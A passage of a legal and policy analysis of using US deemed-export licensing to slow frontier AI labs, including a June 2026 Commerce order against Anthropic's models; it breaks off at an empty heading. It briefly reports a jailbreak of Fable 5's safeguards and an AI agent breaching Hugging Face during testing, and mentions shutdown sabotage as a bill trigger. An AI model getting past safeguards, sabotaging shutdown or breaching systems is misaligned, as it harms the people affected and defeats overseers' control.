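# Denying deemed-export licenses to foreign researchers as a way to slow frontier AI labs

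## How the deemed-export rule works and why it might slow an AI lab

In United States law, a deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's own country, so it requires a government license if sending the same information there would. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the rule as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes the EAR.

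Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, employ many researchers who count as foreign persons. The government could therefore try to slow AI development by putting the labs' technology under export control and refusing the licenses these researchers would need, leaving the labs to work without part of their staff. Export controls exist to keep technology out of other countries' hands, so this policy would turn a side effect, slowing an American company, into the goal. Whether it could work depends heavily on how the regulations define a few ordinary words.

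### An engineer opens a file

Suppose an engineer with Chinese citizenship works for a frontier lab in San Francisco on an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers. She reads a file on the company's server that contains specifications for making an advanced AI chip, a subject on the government's control list. Under the deemed-export rule, her reading the file counts as the lab exporting technology to China. If the lab had no license, it has very likely broken the law.

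BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" to include shipping or transmitting something out of the country and releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. ECRA's definition also covers such transfers, according to the copy of the statute on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US trade law. Because the concept is in the statute as well as the regulation, a lab challenging a license requirement in court would do better to argue about what counts as technology or as a release.

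Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item, by eye or otherwise, and the inspection reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either with a foreign person in speech or writing. Reading a file that contains the technology or code is enough, as is hearing a colleague explain it at a whiteboard. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its own researchers, also lists demonstrations and site visits as examples.

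The word "reveals" narrows the rule. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either, because it discloses nothing. An engineer who walks past a rack of controlled machines has therefore received nothing, and neither has one who could have opened a file but never did. This gives a lab only limited protection, because the same section of the EAR requires a license for any act that causes a release through "access information", which includes passwords and decryption keys, even when a person causes the release to himself.

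BIS's *Part 772*, which defines the EAR's terms, describes technology as, roughly, the information needed to develop, produce, use or repair an item. A chip is an item, and the knowledge of how to make it is technology. Berkeley Lab's *Above EAR99*, written for the lab's staff, distinguishes source code, the program as people write it, from object code, the form that a computer executes. The deemed-export definition covers source code and expressly excludes object code, so the engineer could run a controlled program without a deemed-export license as long as she never saw its source code.

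AI models fit this scheme awkwardly. Their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are probably technology, as Harvard Law Review acknowledges, because together with the model's architecture they form a working copy of the model. Typing a prompt and reading the answer looks much more like running object code. Whether such use counts as receiving technology became a practical question in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two models made by the AI company Anthropic.

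ECRA defines a "foreign person", in CustomsMobile's copy, as any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a protected individual, such as a refugee or asylee. The engineer is a foreign person however many years she has worked in San Francisco, because an H-1B does not make her a permanent resident. Harvard Law Review's shorthand for the category, people who are not "lawful residents or citizens", omits "permanent" and, read literally, would wrongly exempt her. The rule stops applying to her on the day she receives a green card. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* state categorically that the rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalized citizens.

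The EAR's current definitions of "technology," "foreign person," "export" and "release" date from a single final rule (BIS, 2016).

The lab has to address the license question long before she gets access to anything. Upadhyay (2026) explains to employers in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* that a lab petitioning to hire her on Form I-129 must attest either that it needs no license to release controlled technology to her or that it will obtain one before giving her access. A wrong answer is a false statement to the government on top of an unlicensed export. Upadhyay puts the civil fine under the EAR at roughly $374,000 or more per violation. Willful violators face criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. A company can also lose its export privileges, which may be the worst penalty for a firm that sells worldwide.

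### Matching the file to a country

Whether the lab needed a license for that morning's reading depends on what the file contained and which country the law assigns to the reader.

BIS's general policy is to treat a release as an export to the country where the person most recently obtained citizenship or permanent residency, regardless of birthplace. If the engineer had become a Canadian citizen before she moved to California, the lab's disclosure would count as an export to Canada. If she had kept her Chinese passport and later obtained permanent residency in Britain, it would count as an export to Britain. Counting a lab's researchers by birthplace will therefore overestimate the reach of an EAR control. The arms-export rules (the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department runs) are much stricter. Under those, as Boston College notes, a release counts as an export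 to every country in which the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency.

BIS maintains the Commerce Control List, whose entries each carry a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers, the E for technology, and the remaining digits identify the entry. Each entry gives the reasons for the control, such as national security or regional stability, and a table in the EAR called the Commerce Country Chart shows which reasons require a license for each country. Some entries name the countries directly instead. The same file can therefore require a license for the Chinese engineer but not for a French colleague, so the lab has to check each person against each file.

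Most things Americans make are not on the list. Items that are subject to the EAR but not listed fall into a residual class called EAR99. Exporters can usually send EAR99 items abroad without a license, unless the destination is under embargo, the recipient is on a government blacklist or the recipient intends one of a handful of forbidden uses, such as certain military-intelligence work. Even for EAR99 items, though, BIS can send one company what lawyers call an is-informed letter, a confidential notice that a particular kind of transaction now needs a license. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was an is-informed letter.

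4E091 was the entry for the weights of the most advanced AI models. BIS created it in January 2025 as part of a wider package, the AI Diffusion Rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would drop the package and formally did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which adds that BIS had never enforced the rule. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the removal of 4E091 among the changes that took effect on 19 November 2026. In February, Upadhyay had warned employers that "certain AI model training parameters" might need a license before a foreign colleague could see them. That warning has much less basis now that the entry is gone, at least until BIS writes a new one.

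### From a refused license to slower research

The proposal is meant to slow a lab in four steps. First, BIS places AI technology under export control through a new ECCN or an is-informed letter. The lab's foreign staff then need licenses to keep seeing that technology. BIS refuses the licenses, and research slows because the people who did the work no longer can.

Each step in this chain applies only to what the previous step covered, so the rule's reach narrows as it goes. A control on model weights would not cover a training method that exists only in a researcher's head and conversations, unless BIS wrote the entry to include methods. A license requirement for China would not affect Canadian or French researchers. Officials must also decide to refuse an application, and a control with a generous licensing policy would produce paperwork and some delay but few refusals. The last step, from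 refusal to a slower lab, is the least certain, because a refusal removes only one researcher's access to one body of information. She keeps her visa and her job, and she can still work on anything the control does not cover, including whatever the field publishes openly. The lab can also give her old project to a colleague who needs no license.

The deemed-export rule doesn't cover the main inputs to a frontier model, and chips are the clearest case. BIS's strongest AI rules are about chips, but they apply when chips leave the country or change hands abroad. The November 2026 rule, for example, requires licenses for advanced chips going to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. An American lab that installs the same chips in Texas exports nothing. It also doesn't make a deemed export when a foreign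 engineer uses them, because the definition covers technology and source code but not hardware.

The deemed-export rule also does not cover training runs, the long computations in which models learn their weights. It does not limit how much computing a lab may use or how long a run may last, and a run that citizens and green-card holders can operate needs no license. The other large gap is that the rule does not apply to citizens or green-card holders at all, wherever they were born. A lab whose key people hold green cards could therefore respond to a total refusal of licenses by reshuffling some teams, while a lab with many recent arrivals on temporary visas would be in a much worse position. How much the policy slowed a company would depend on the immigration status of its workforce, which has no obvious connection to how dangerous its models are.

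Moving the affected staff to a foreign office would not exempt a lab from the control. Sending the technology to London is an ordinary export, and sharing it with a foreign person counts as a release whether it happens in the United States or abroad.

### Why anyone would use so indirect a tool

The deemed-export rule is attractive as a way to slow a lab because the legal authority already exists. ECRA and the EAR are in force, with licensing officers and penalties, whereas Congress has not given any official an express power to order a lab to stop training a model. BIS can use them without a vote or even a public rule. Anthropic received the letter without warning on 12 June 2026 and responded by withdrawing the two models from all its users.

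Calls to slow AI development also grew over the year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged a slower pace in an essay published on 12 September, and the heads of several rival companies agreed with him, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* recounts. President Trump dismissed the calls two days later and described the claim that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax". BIS answers to the president, so it will not refuse deemed-export licenses to slow the labs under an administration that does not want to slow them, but a later administration that did could start without waiting for Congress.

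Two bills now before the House would create a more direct power. The broader one is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July 2026 by Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of such a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The bill defines that risk by thresholds such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew an order only on a fresh finding. The Secretary would carry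 the burden of justifying the order at a hearing. Violations could cost up to $10 million each per day.

An order of that kind would apply to the training run itself and to everyone working on it, whatever their citizenship. It would also be short, open to challenge and based on a stated danger, none of which is true of a standing refusal to license foreign staff. The bill would also affect the deemed-export route, because Section 8 would be the only means by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed it in that form, officials who refused licenses because they thought a model catastrophically dangerous would be open to the argument that they had used the wrong statute. They could presumably still refuse on ordinary national-security grounds.

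The other bill is narrower than its name suggests. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, from Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to stop running a model for users, cut off access or shut the system down. It covers systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, and only companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The department could act only after a "covered incident" outside structured testing, such as a loss of control or sabotage of a shutdown instruction. The bill does not explicitly give the department power over training runs. It might not even cover the incident that preceded it, in which an agent built on OpenAI's models breached the AI platform Hugging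 Face, because, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, that breach began inside an internal test of an unreleased model.

Neither bill had become law by 1 December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wanted it passed before the new Congress convened in January. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. She released a new summary on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Bills that do not pass before a Congress ends lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats,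 who look more likely to take up the bills, will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

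## Bringing frontier AI technology under a license requirement

BIS can deny a deemed-export license only where the rules require one, and as of December 2026 they rarely require one for the technology used to build AI models. Without a license, the Chinese engineer at the San Francisco lab could read the training code for an unreleased model, discuss its architecture with colleagues and copy its weights, unless BIS had sent her employer a letter or one of the special rules for unlisted items applied. To slow the lab by denying licenses, officials would first have to write a control that covered the code, architecture and weights.

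### What a lab owns and what the list covers

BIS has given more thought to weights than to a lab's other assets. It classified them as technology when it listed them under 4E091 (the E stands for technology). BIS deleted that entry in November and has not replaced it, so the weights of an unpublished model are now EAR99. The deemed-export definition covers transferring technology as well as revealing it, so it would apply to a foreign engineer who took a copy of the weights. If the engineer only looked at the file, the lab might be able to argue that it revealed no technology, because a person learns nothing by scrolling through billions of numbers.

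Training code is source code, and it too is EAR99. The Commerce Control List's software entries cover programs for particular purposes, such as designing or making listed chips and computers, and training a language model is not one of them. A lab that wrote its own chip-design software would have to check that software's classification separately.

A model's architecture and training methods count as technology because a developer needs them to build the model. BIS left them out when it controlled model weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that created 4E091. It reasoned that architectures and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. That is a sensible view of what a foreign government would most want to steal, though it is weakest at the frontier, where labs keep their best training methods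 secret. It is also a poor guide to slowing a lab, because researchers work mostly on methods and code, and many of them probably never need their own copy of the weights.

Unpublished results are harder to classify because the EAR has no category for them. A log showing which training runs failed and why is probably technology, because it helps someone develop a model, but a benchmark score alone probably isn't. No control list entry covers either, and results that a lab intends to publish openly may fall outside the EAR.

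Chip designs are the main exception. Some frontier labs design their own AI chips, and since October 2022 the list has covered the most advanced chips under 3A090, the computers that contain them under 4A090, and the associated software and technology. The November 2026 rule kept these entries and built its new restrictions on them, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The chip files are more likely to need a license than anything else on the lab's servers.

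Model outputs have no fixed classification under the EAR. A model can write a cake recipe or describe a chip-making process, and whether each answer is controlled technology depends only on its content.

### The short life of 4E091

4E091 took effect on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* on the legal-news site Mondaq. It did not cover published weights, or closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest published model, so the threshold would have risen whenever someone released a bigger open model. At the time, BIS believed that no existing model met the definition but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

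The license requirement was worldwide, with a presumption of refusal outside a list of 18 allied and partner countries. A companion provision, the foreign direct product rule, extended the control to weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on certain American-controlled chips. BIS justified the worldwide scope by pointing out that a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, and that some risk of theft or diversion exists even with a trustworthy recipient in an allied country. The rule deliberately let people abroad keep using even the most advanced models through apps and programming interfaces, because it controlled where copies of the weights were stored.

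Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the agency, told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule pending its formal rescission, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule.

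Formal removal took another eighteen months. On 26 February 2026 BIS sent the White House a rule for review that would apparently have carried out part of the removal, then withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the law that requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. From this, the law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights, was still legally in effect. Miller & Chevalier (2026), another law firm, still described it as unenforced but unrescinded in mid-year. The November rule deleted both 4E091 and, as Holland & Knight note, the foreign direct product rule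 that went with it.

A lab that sent covered weights abroad during those eighteen months was relying on BIS's promise not to enforce a license requirement that was still law. It is therefore easier for BIS to stop enforcing an entry on the control list than to remove it. A future administration that wanted to control weights would have to write a new entry and keep enforcing it, rather than simply start enforcing 4E091 again.

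### How the AI rules treated foreign staff

Adding model weights or training methods to the export control list would not automatically require a lab to seek licenses for its own foreign researchers. BIS can list an item and still exempt deemed exports, as it did with its best-known AI controls.

Section 742.6 of the EAR contains the license requirements for advanced chips. It excluded deemed exports from the October 2022 requirements and kept the exclusion when BIS widened them in October 2023. A lab therefore needed no license to show a Chinese engineer technology that only those rules controlled. It would still need one for the engineer who opened the file of chip specifications, because advanced processors also fall under older entries. One of these, 3E002, covers know-how for designing or making processor cores that perform several floating-point vector calculations at once, which describes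 most AI chips. BIS controls it for national-security reasons and does not exempt deemed exports. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes for November 2026 does not include the repeal of the chip-rule exclusion.

The exclusion fits BIS's stated purpose for the chip rules. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the 2022 controls as a way to restrict exports to China that would advance its military modernization and surveillance. Chips in a Chinese data center do that directly. A Chinese engineer working on chips in California might eventually take knowledge home, but until then she helps an American company stay ahead.

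BIS explained a similar choice more openly in September 2024, when it added quantum computing and several other advanced technologies to the list. According to *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS exempted certain deemed exports to avoid disrupting ongoing research and development. For others, it issued a general license, which spares companies from applying person by person but requires annual reports.

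The weights rule made similar allowances. According to Mondaq, some deemed exports of 4E091 weights would have needed no license if the recipient was a permanent employee. The license requirement would still have applied to short-term staff, visitors and any nationalities BIS left out of the exemption. BIS's reasoning in the rule was almost entirely about copies stored outside the United States, rather than access within a lab's own offices.

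An official who wanted to slow a lab would instead have to write a control that deliberately disrupted ongoing research, which would be in tension with ECRA. As BIS cites the statute, national security requires American leadership in science and technology, and officials must keep evaluating how export controls affect that leadership. A control could still be lawful if officials justified it by the technology's military value to other countries. But the record would have to contain that justification, and a memo in which officials wrote that they aimed to slow the American company would help the company's lawyers challenge the control.

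### Four ways to write a new control

Officials have four instruments for this, and the table compares how quickly each can act and how long it lasts.

| Route | Speed | Procedure | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ECCN on the control list | Often a year or more of preparation, then immediate effect | Published rule after review by other agencies; no prior public comment needed | Until BIS publishes another rule |
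| 0Y521 series | Probably weeks to months | Published rule, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments | One year, renewable |
| ECRA's emerging-technology section (50 U.S.C. 4817) | Slowest, though interim controls can come first | Identification by several agencies, with public notice and comment | Until BIS changes the control |
| Is-informed letter | Days | Notice to one company | Until BIS withdraws it |

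A new ECCN is the most complete of these options. BIS could define the item as, for example, technology and source code for developing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It could require a license for every country and leave out the usual exemption for deemed exports. In a 2026 rule, BIS took the position that ECRA lets it make such changes in a final rule without first asking for public comment. The delay comes from consultation within the government. BIS spent about a year consulting the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies before it issued the January 2025 rule. The November 2026 rule also divided the agencies. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes BIS's unusual statement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

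The 0Y521 series is a temporary classification for items that have no entry on the control list yet. The Y is replaced by a letter for the kind of item, so a temporary control on training methods would be 0E521 (E for technology) and one on training code would be 0D521 (D for software). BIS can use the series when an item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or when foreign policy justifies a control. The license requirement applies to every country except Canada, so a lab would need licenses for French and British researchers as well as Chinese ones. The control expires after a year unless BIS renews it. Renewal normally depends on the United States having proposed the same control to one of the international export-control groups, which would be awkward if the government's real concern was its own companies.

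BIS has already used this series for AI. In January 2020 it put a 0D521 control on software specially designed to train neural networks to analyze satellite and other geospatial imagery, and it renewed the control the following year. The control was so narrow that few companies noticed it. A general control on the methods behind language models would be far broader but would use the same procedure.

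ECRA also covers technology that the existing lists have missed. Under 50 U.S.C. 4817, an interagency process identifies "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and the Commerce Department then controls their export. The department must at least require a license for exports to countries under a U.S. embargo, including an arms embargo, so any such control covers China. In November 2018, when BIS first set out to use this power, it asked for public comment on fourteen categories of technology, including AI. It has since used the section to control narrow items, such as software for designing the newest kind of transistor, but never general AI methods.

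Section 4817 is difficult to use for slowing a lab because the agencies must consider how a control would affect the technology's development in the United States, which Congress plainly meant as a reason for caution. They must also consider whether the technology is being developed abroad anyway and whether a control would do much to limit its spread. Officials could weigh these factors and go ahead, but harm to American development would count against the control. The section can work faster than it appears to, because the Commerce Department may impose interim controls while the longer process runs. The statute mentions informing a person that an export needs a license as one way to do so.

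Is-informed letters are the quickest way for BIS to impose a license requirement. Several sections of the EAR allow them where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in a forbidden use or with a forbidden user. The letter binds the company when it arrives. In August 2022 BIS sent letters to the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD about sales to China, and about six weeks later it turned the restriction into the general chip rule. BIS can also withdraw the letters quickly. In May 2025 it wrote to the leading suppliers of chip-design software, then withdrew those letters about six weeks later, in early July, as part of a trade deal with China.

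The November 2026 rule added another provision of this kind. According to WilmerHale, it lets BIS notify companies, individually or by amending the EAR, that they need a license to export "specified" items to certain persons or destinations. The rule concerns chips in overseas data centers, so using the provision to keep a lab's employees away from training code would be a stretch. Lawyers already dispute whether BIS had the authority for its June letter to Anthropic.

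A letter also covers only the company that receives it, which would be an advantage if officials were worried about one lab. To slow the whole field, they would have to write to every frontier lab at about the same time, or the restricted lab's foreign researchers could continue their work at a competitor. The letters would work best as a first step, replaced by a 0Y521 control and then a permanent entry. The regulations don't prevent BIS from doing all three within a year, provided that the other agencies agree.

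### When an answer is itself controlled technology

Another theory is that no new control is necessary because the list already covers some of what a frontier model writes. Under this theory, the EAR defines technology by what the information is for, regardless of who or what produced it. So if the Chinese engineer asks a model how to make a listed chip, and the answer contains details that a listed entry covers, the lab has released controlled technology to her just as if a colleague had explained it. The same would be true if the answer taught her to develop certain kinds of hacking tools, because the list also covers that know-how.

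The theory is sound, but it covers much less than it first seems to. Published information is outside the EAR, so a model that repeats what is in textbooks and papers releases nothing controlled. Many technology entries also cover only "required" information, which is roughly the part peculiarly responsible for a product reaching the performance that puts it on the control list. General advice about chip-making would not qualify. The model's answer also has to be at least roughly correct, since a wrong description of a manufacturing process doesn't help anyone make the product.

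BIS's older statements about cloud computing are sometimes relevant here, but they support the labs only in part. The agency had long advised that selling computing capacity is not an export, because the seller sends the customer no product, software or technology. The November 2026 rule departs from that advice for advanced chips in foreign data centers. WilmerHale doubts whether ECRA allows all of it, noting that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed. A customer who rents a server gets back the results of her own program, but a chatbot may give her information she never had. So even if the cloud guidance is right, a lab could be releasing technology when a particular answer contains it.

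The output theory cannot easily support a ban on using the model, because it treats only particular answers as releases, and most answers contain no controlled technology. A lab could comply by training the model to refuse questions about listed subjects, or by filtering the answers that foreign users receive, without removing anyone's account. The engineer could still ask it to debug her training code, because training code is EAR99 whoever writes it. That would change if BIS listed AI development methods. An in-house model that proposed a better training method would then release controlled technology every time a foreign researcher read its suggestion, and the model would become much less useful to a lab whose staff rely on it for their daily work. Combined with a new ECCN for these methods, the output theory would probably slow a lab more than a control on weights.

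Some of a model's answers could instead fall under the arms rules (ITAR), which cover "technical data", meaning information required to design, produce, operate or repair the weapons and other military items on the US Munitions List. The rules exempt public-domain information and general scientific and engineering principles. A detailed, unpublished design for a missile guidance system would be technical data whether an engineer or a model wrote it, and the State Department would treat showing it to a foreign person in California as an export.

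Putting the technology under ITAR would almost completely bar Chinese nationals from access. China is under a US arms embargo, and the State Department's policy is to deny licenses for China. The exemptions companies use for other countries are generally unavailable, and a company that knows of a release to a Chinese national must report it to the department. Because ITAR counts past citizenships, the bar would also cover a Canadian researcher who gave up Chinese citizenship years ago. Green-card holders could still see the data, as they can under the EAR.

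Very few people at a frontier lab work with this kind of information. The most exposed are probably the staff who test whether a model will help someone build a weapon, since their job is to draw out answers that ITAR might cover. A lab could assign that work only to citizens and green-card holders. Its testing team would be smaller, but the foreign researchers who make its models more capable could continue their work.

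## The June 2026 order on foreign nationals at Anthropic

Only one known order has required a frontier lab to obtain licenses before its own foreign staff could use its models. The Commerce Department sent it to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 and withdrew it eighteen days later. To the extent officials explained the order, they were worried about hacking, not the pace of Anthropic's research. The episode is still the closest thing to a trial of the policy, though it was short and messy.

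### From release to withdrawal

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It asked companies to show the government new models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before giving other partners access, according to Gold's *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (2026). Companies could decline, and the order gave officials no way to stop a release.

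A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

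Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Lutnick wrote that the company needed a license before any export or transfer of either model, including deemed exports, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a copy obtained by Bloomberg (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). He threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, The Irish Times, 2026).

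Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic could have identified the foreign nationals on its own staff far more easily, since an employer has some record of each worker's immigration status.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and "Anthropic's foreign national employees". The list included more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for the next four days Anthropic's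 foreign researchers could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

On 30 June Lutnick announced that BIS had withdrawn the 12 June controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, which expressly included deemed exports. Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale the next day. In the meantime it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts the classifier's success rate against Amazon's technique at over 99%. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

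### The government's defense

The fullest defense of the order came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to law professor Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyberweapon. He said officials imposed the license requirement as a last resort, after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

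If that is right, the choice of export law makes some sense. The 2 June order gave officials no power to recall a model, but BIS could impose a license requirement the same day. The choice of law also explains the focus on foreigners, because BIS can't use export controls to stop an American company selling to Americans at home. An order covering every foreign person was about as close to a recall as the Commerce Department could get. According to Semafor, officials also had a more conventional export concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company.

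Anthropic disputes the seriousness of the jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also produced a working demonstration of an attack for one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. These are Anthropic's own tests, but outsiders gave the company some support. More than 150 security experts signed an open letter asking officials to lift the restrictions. People close to the matter also told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch days earlier.

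The order's narrow target also weakened the government's case, because officials did not restrict OpenAI's models, which had shown comparable abilities. The administration said the order was unrelated to its other disputes with Anthropic, which was then suing the Pentagon for naming it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth undercut that claim by presenting the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

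Neither side's account of the jailbreak gives a reason to restrict Anthropic's own researchers. A jailbreak matters when a customer uses it to get past safeguards, but the people who build and test those safeguards often need to work without them. Lutnick also exempted the company's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction while still keeping Fable 5 from the public. The restriction on staff was probably a by-product of the broad category "foreign person", although some officials had already considered restricting foreign staff for its own sake.

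### What happened to the foreign staff

Anthropic stated on 12 June that the directive covered its foreign employees. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the company cut off their access to both models. Little else is public about the company's internal arrangements. Financial Express' *Claude Fable's Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* appeared a few days after the order, when Anthropic had not commented on its foreign employees' internal access, and the article guessed at that access based largely on where executives came from.

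Lutnick used the term "foreign person", which excludes green-card holders and refugees, so an engineer born in India who held a green card could have kept using the models. Anthropic's statement referred to "any foreign national", which in ordinary English includes green-card holders. It is not clear whether the company followed the narrower legal definition when it decided whom to lock out, or whether employees who were US citizens kept their access while the models were unavailable to customers.

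Employees were confused for days. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, drawing on the New York Times, describes managers giving several explanations. Some staff heard that the problem was foreign companies getting access, and others that someone had found a serious security flaw. One employee wondered whether officials wanted the company to survive.

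No published account seems to show whether research slowed, but any effect was probably small. Lutnick named two finished models and did not mention training code, training methods or models still in development. Foreign researchers could still design the next model and use Anthropic's older models to help write code. Their work would have suffered mainly if it required Fable 5 or Mythos 5 itself, for example to study how the model behaved or to train it further. The restriction on Mythos 5 lasted two weeks for staff, too short for most research delays to become visible from outside.

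Even good internal figures would be hard to interpret, because the order disrupted Anthropic in several ways. The company sent senior technical staff to Washington, answered worried customers, and built the new classifier in a hurry. Any American researcher who spent those two weeks on the classifier was also kept from her usual work. A standing refusal of licenses would disrupt the company differently, with far less emergency work but a lasting loss of access for particular people.

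The order also did not test license denials. Lutnick's first letter explained how Anthropic could apply for licenses, but he restored access by removing the requirement, first for some users and then for all. Nobody has reported that BIS granted or denied an individual application for an Anthropic employee. The episode shows that BIS can impose a license requirement on a lab's staff within hours, and that it dropped this one when it settled with the company.

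### The idea of a bar at every lab

*Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, an article in the technology news site The Information, reported that administration officials had considered a much wider restriction before the letter. According to Just Security's summary of the reporting, officials had floated barring foreign employees at American labs from access to frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order.

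Accounts from two other news organizations fit this. A source with knowledge of the early discussions told Gold that someone had suggested banning foreign nationals from working on such models, but that the idea never reached a draft of the order. The Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reports that in the days before the letter, the industry had been working to ensure that foreign researchers could keep developing the most advanced models. This was happening while companies were helping the government carry out the executive order, so they evidently did not think leaving the ban out of the text had settled the matter.

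The reports differ on what the ban would have covered. The Information describes a ban on access to models, whereas Gold's source described a ban on working on them. A ban on access to finished models might still let a foreign researcher write training code, but a ban on working on frontier models would end her job as it stood. The Financial Times reports that the letter to Anthropic banned foreign researchers from developing advanced models. That overstates what Lutnick wrote, since he restricted only two models that Anthropic had already finished.

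The evidence that officials considered a bar is reasonably good, but it comes from unnamed people, and no draft text is public. The reports also don't show how senior the officials were or how far the discussion went. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that keeping America's lead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. This account is second-hand, from The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes The Information's reporting.

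A letter to one company leaves foreign researchers free to move to a competitor. A ban at every lab would have prevented that, but nothing in the reports suggests that officials wanted to. The companies' successful lobbying also shows how much resistance such a policy would meet, even when presented as a security measure. In the week before the letter, the administration had signed a national security memorandum that offered labs help with vetting staff, which assumes that foreign researchers will stay.

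### The two legal grounds

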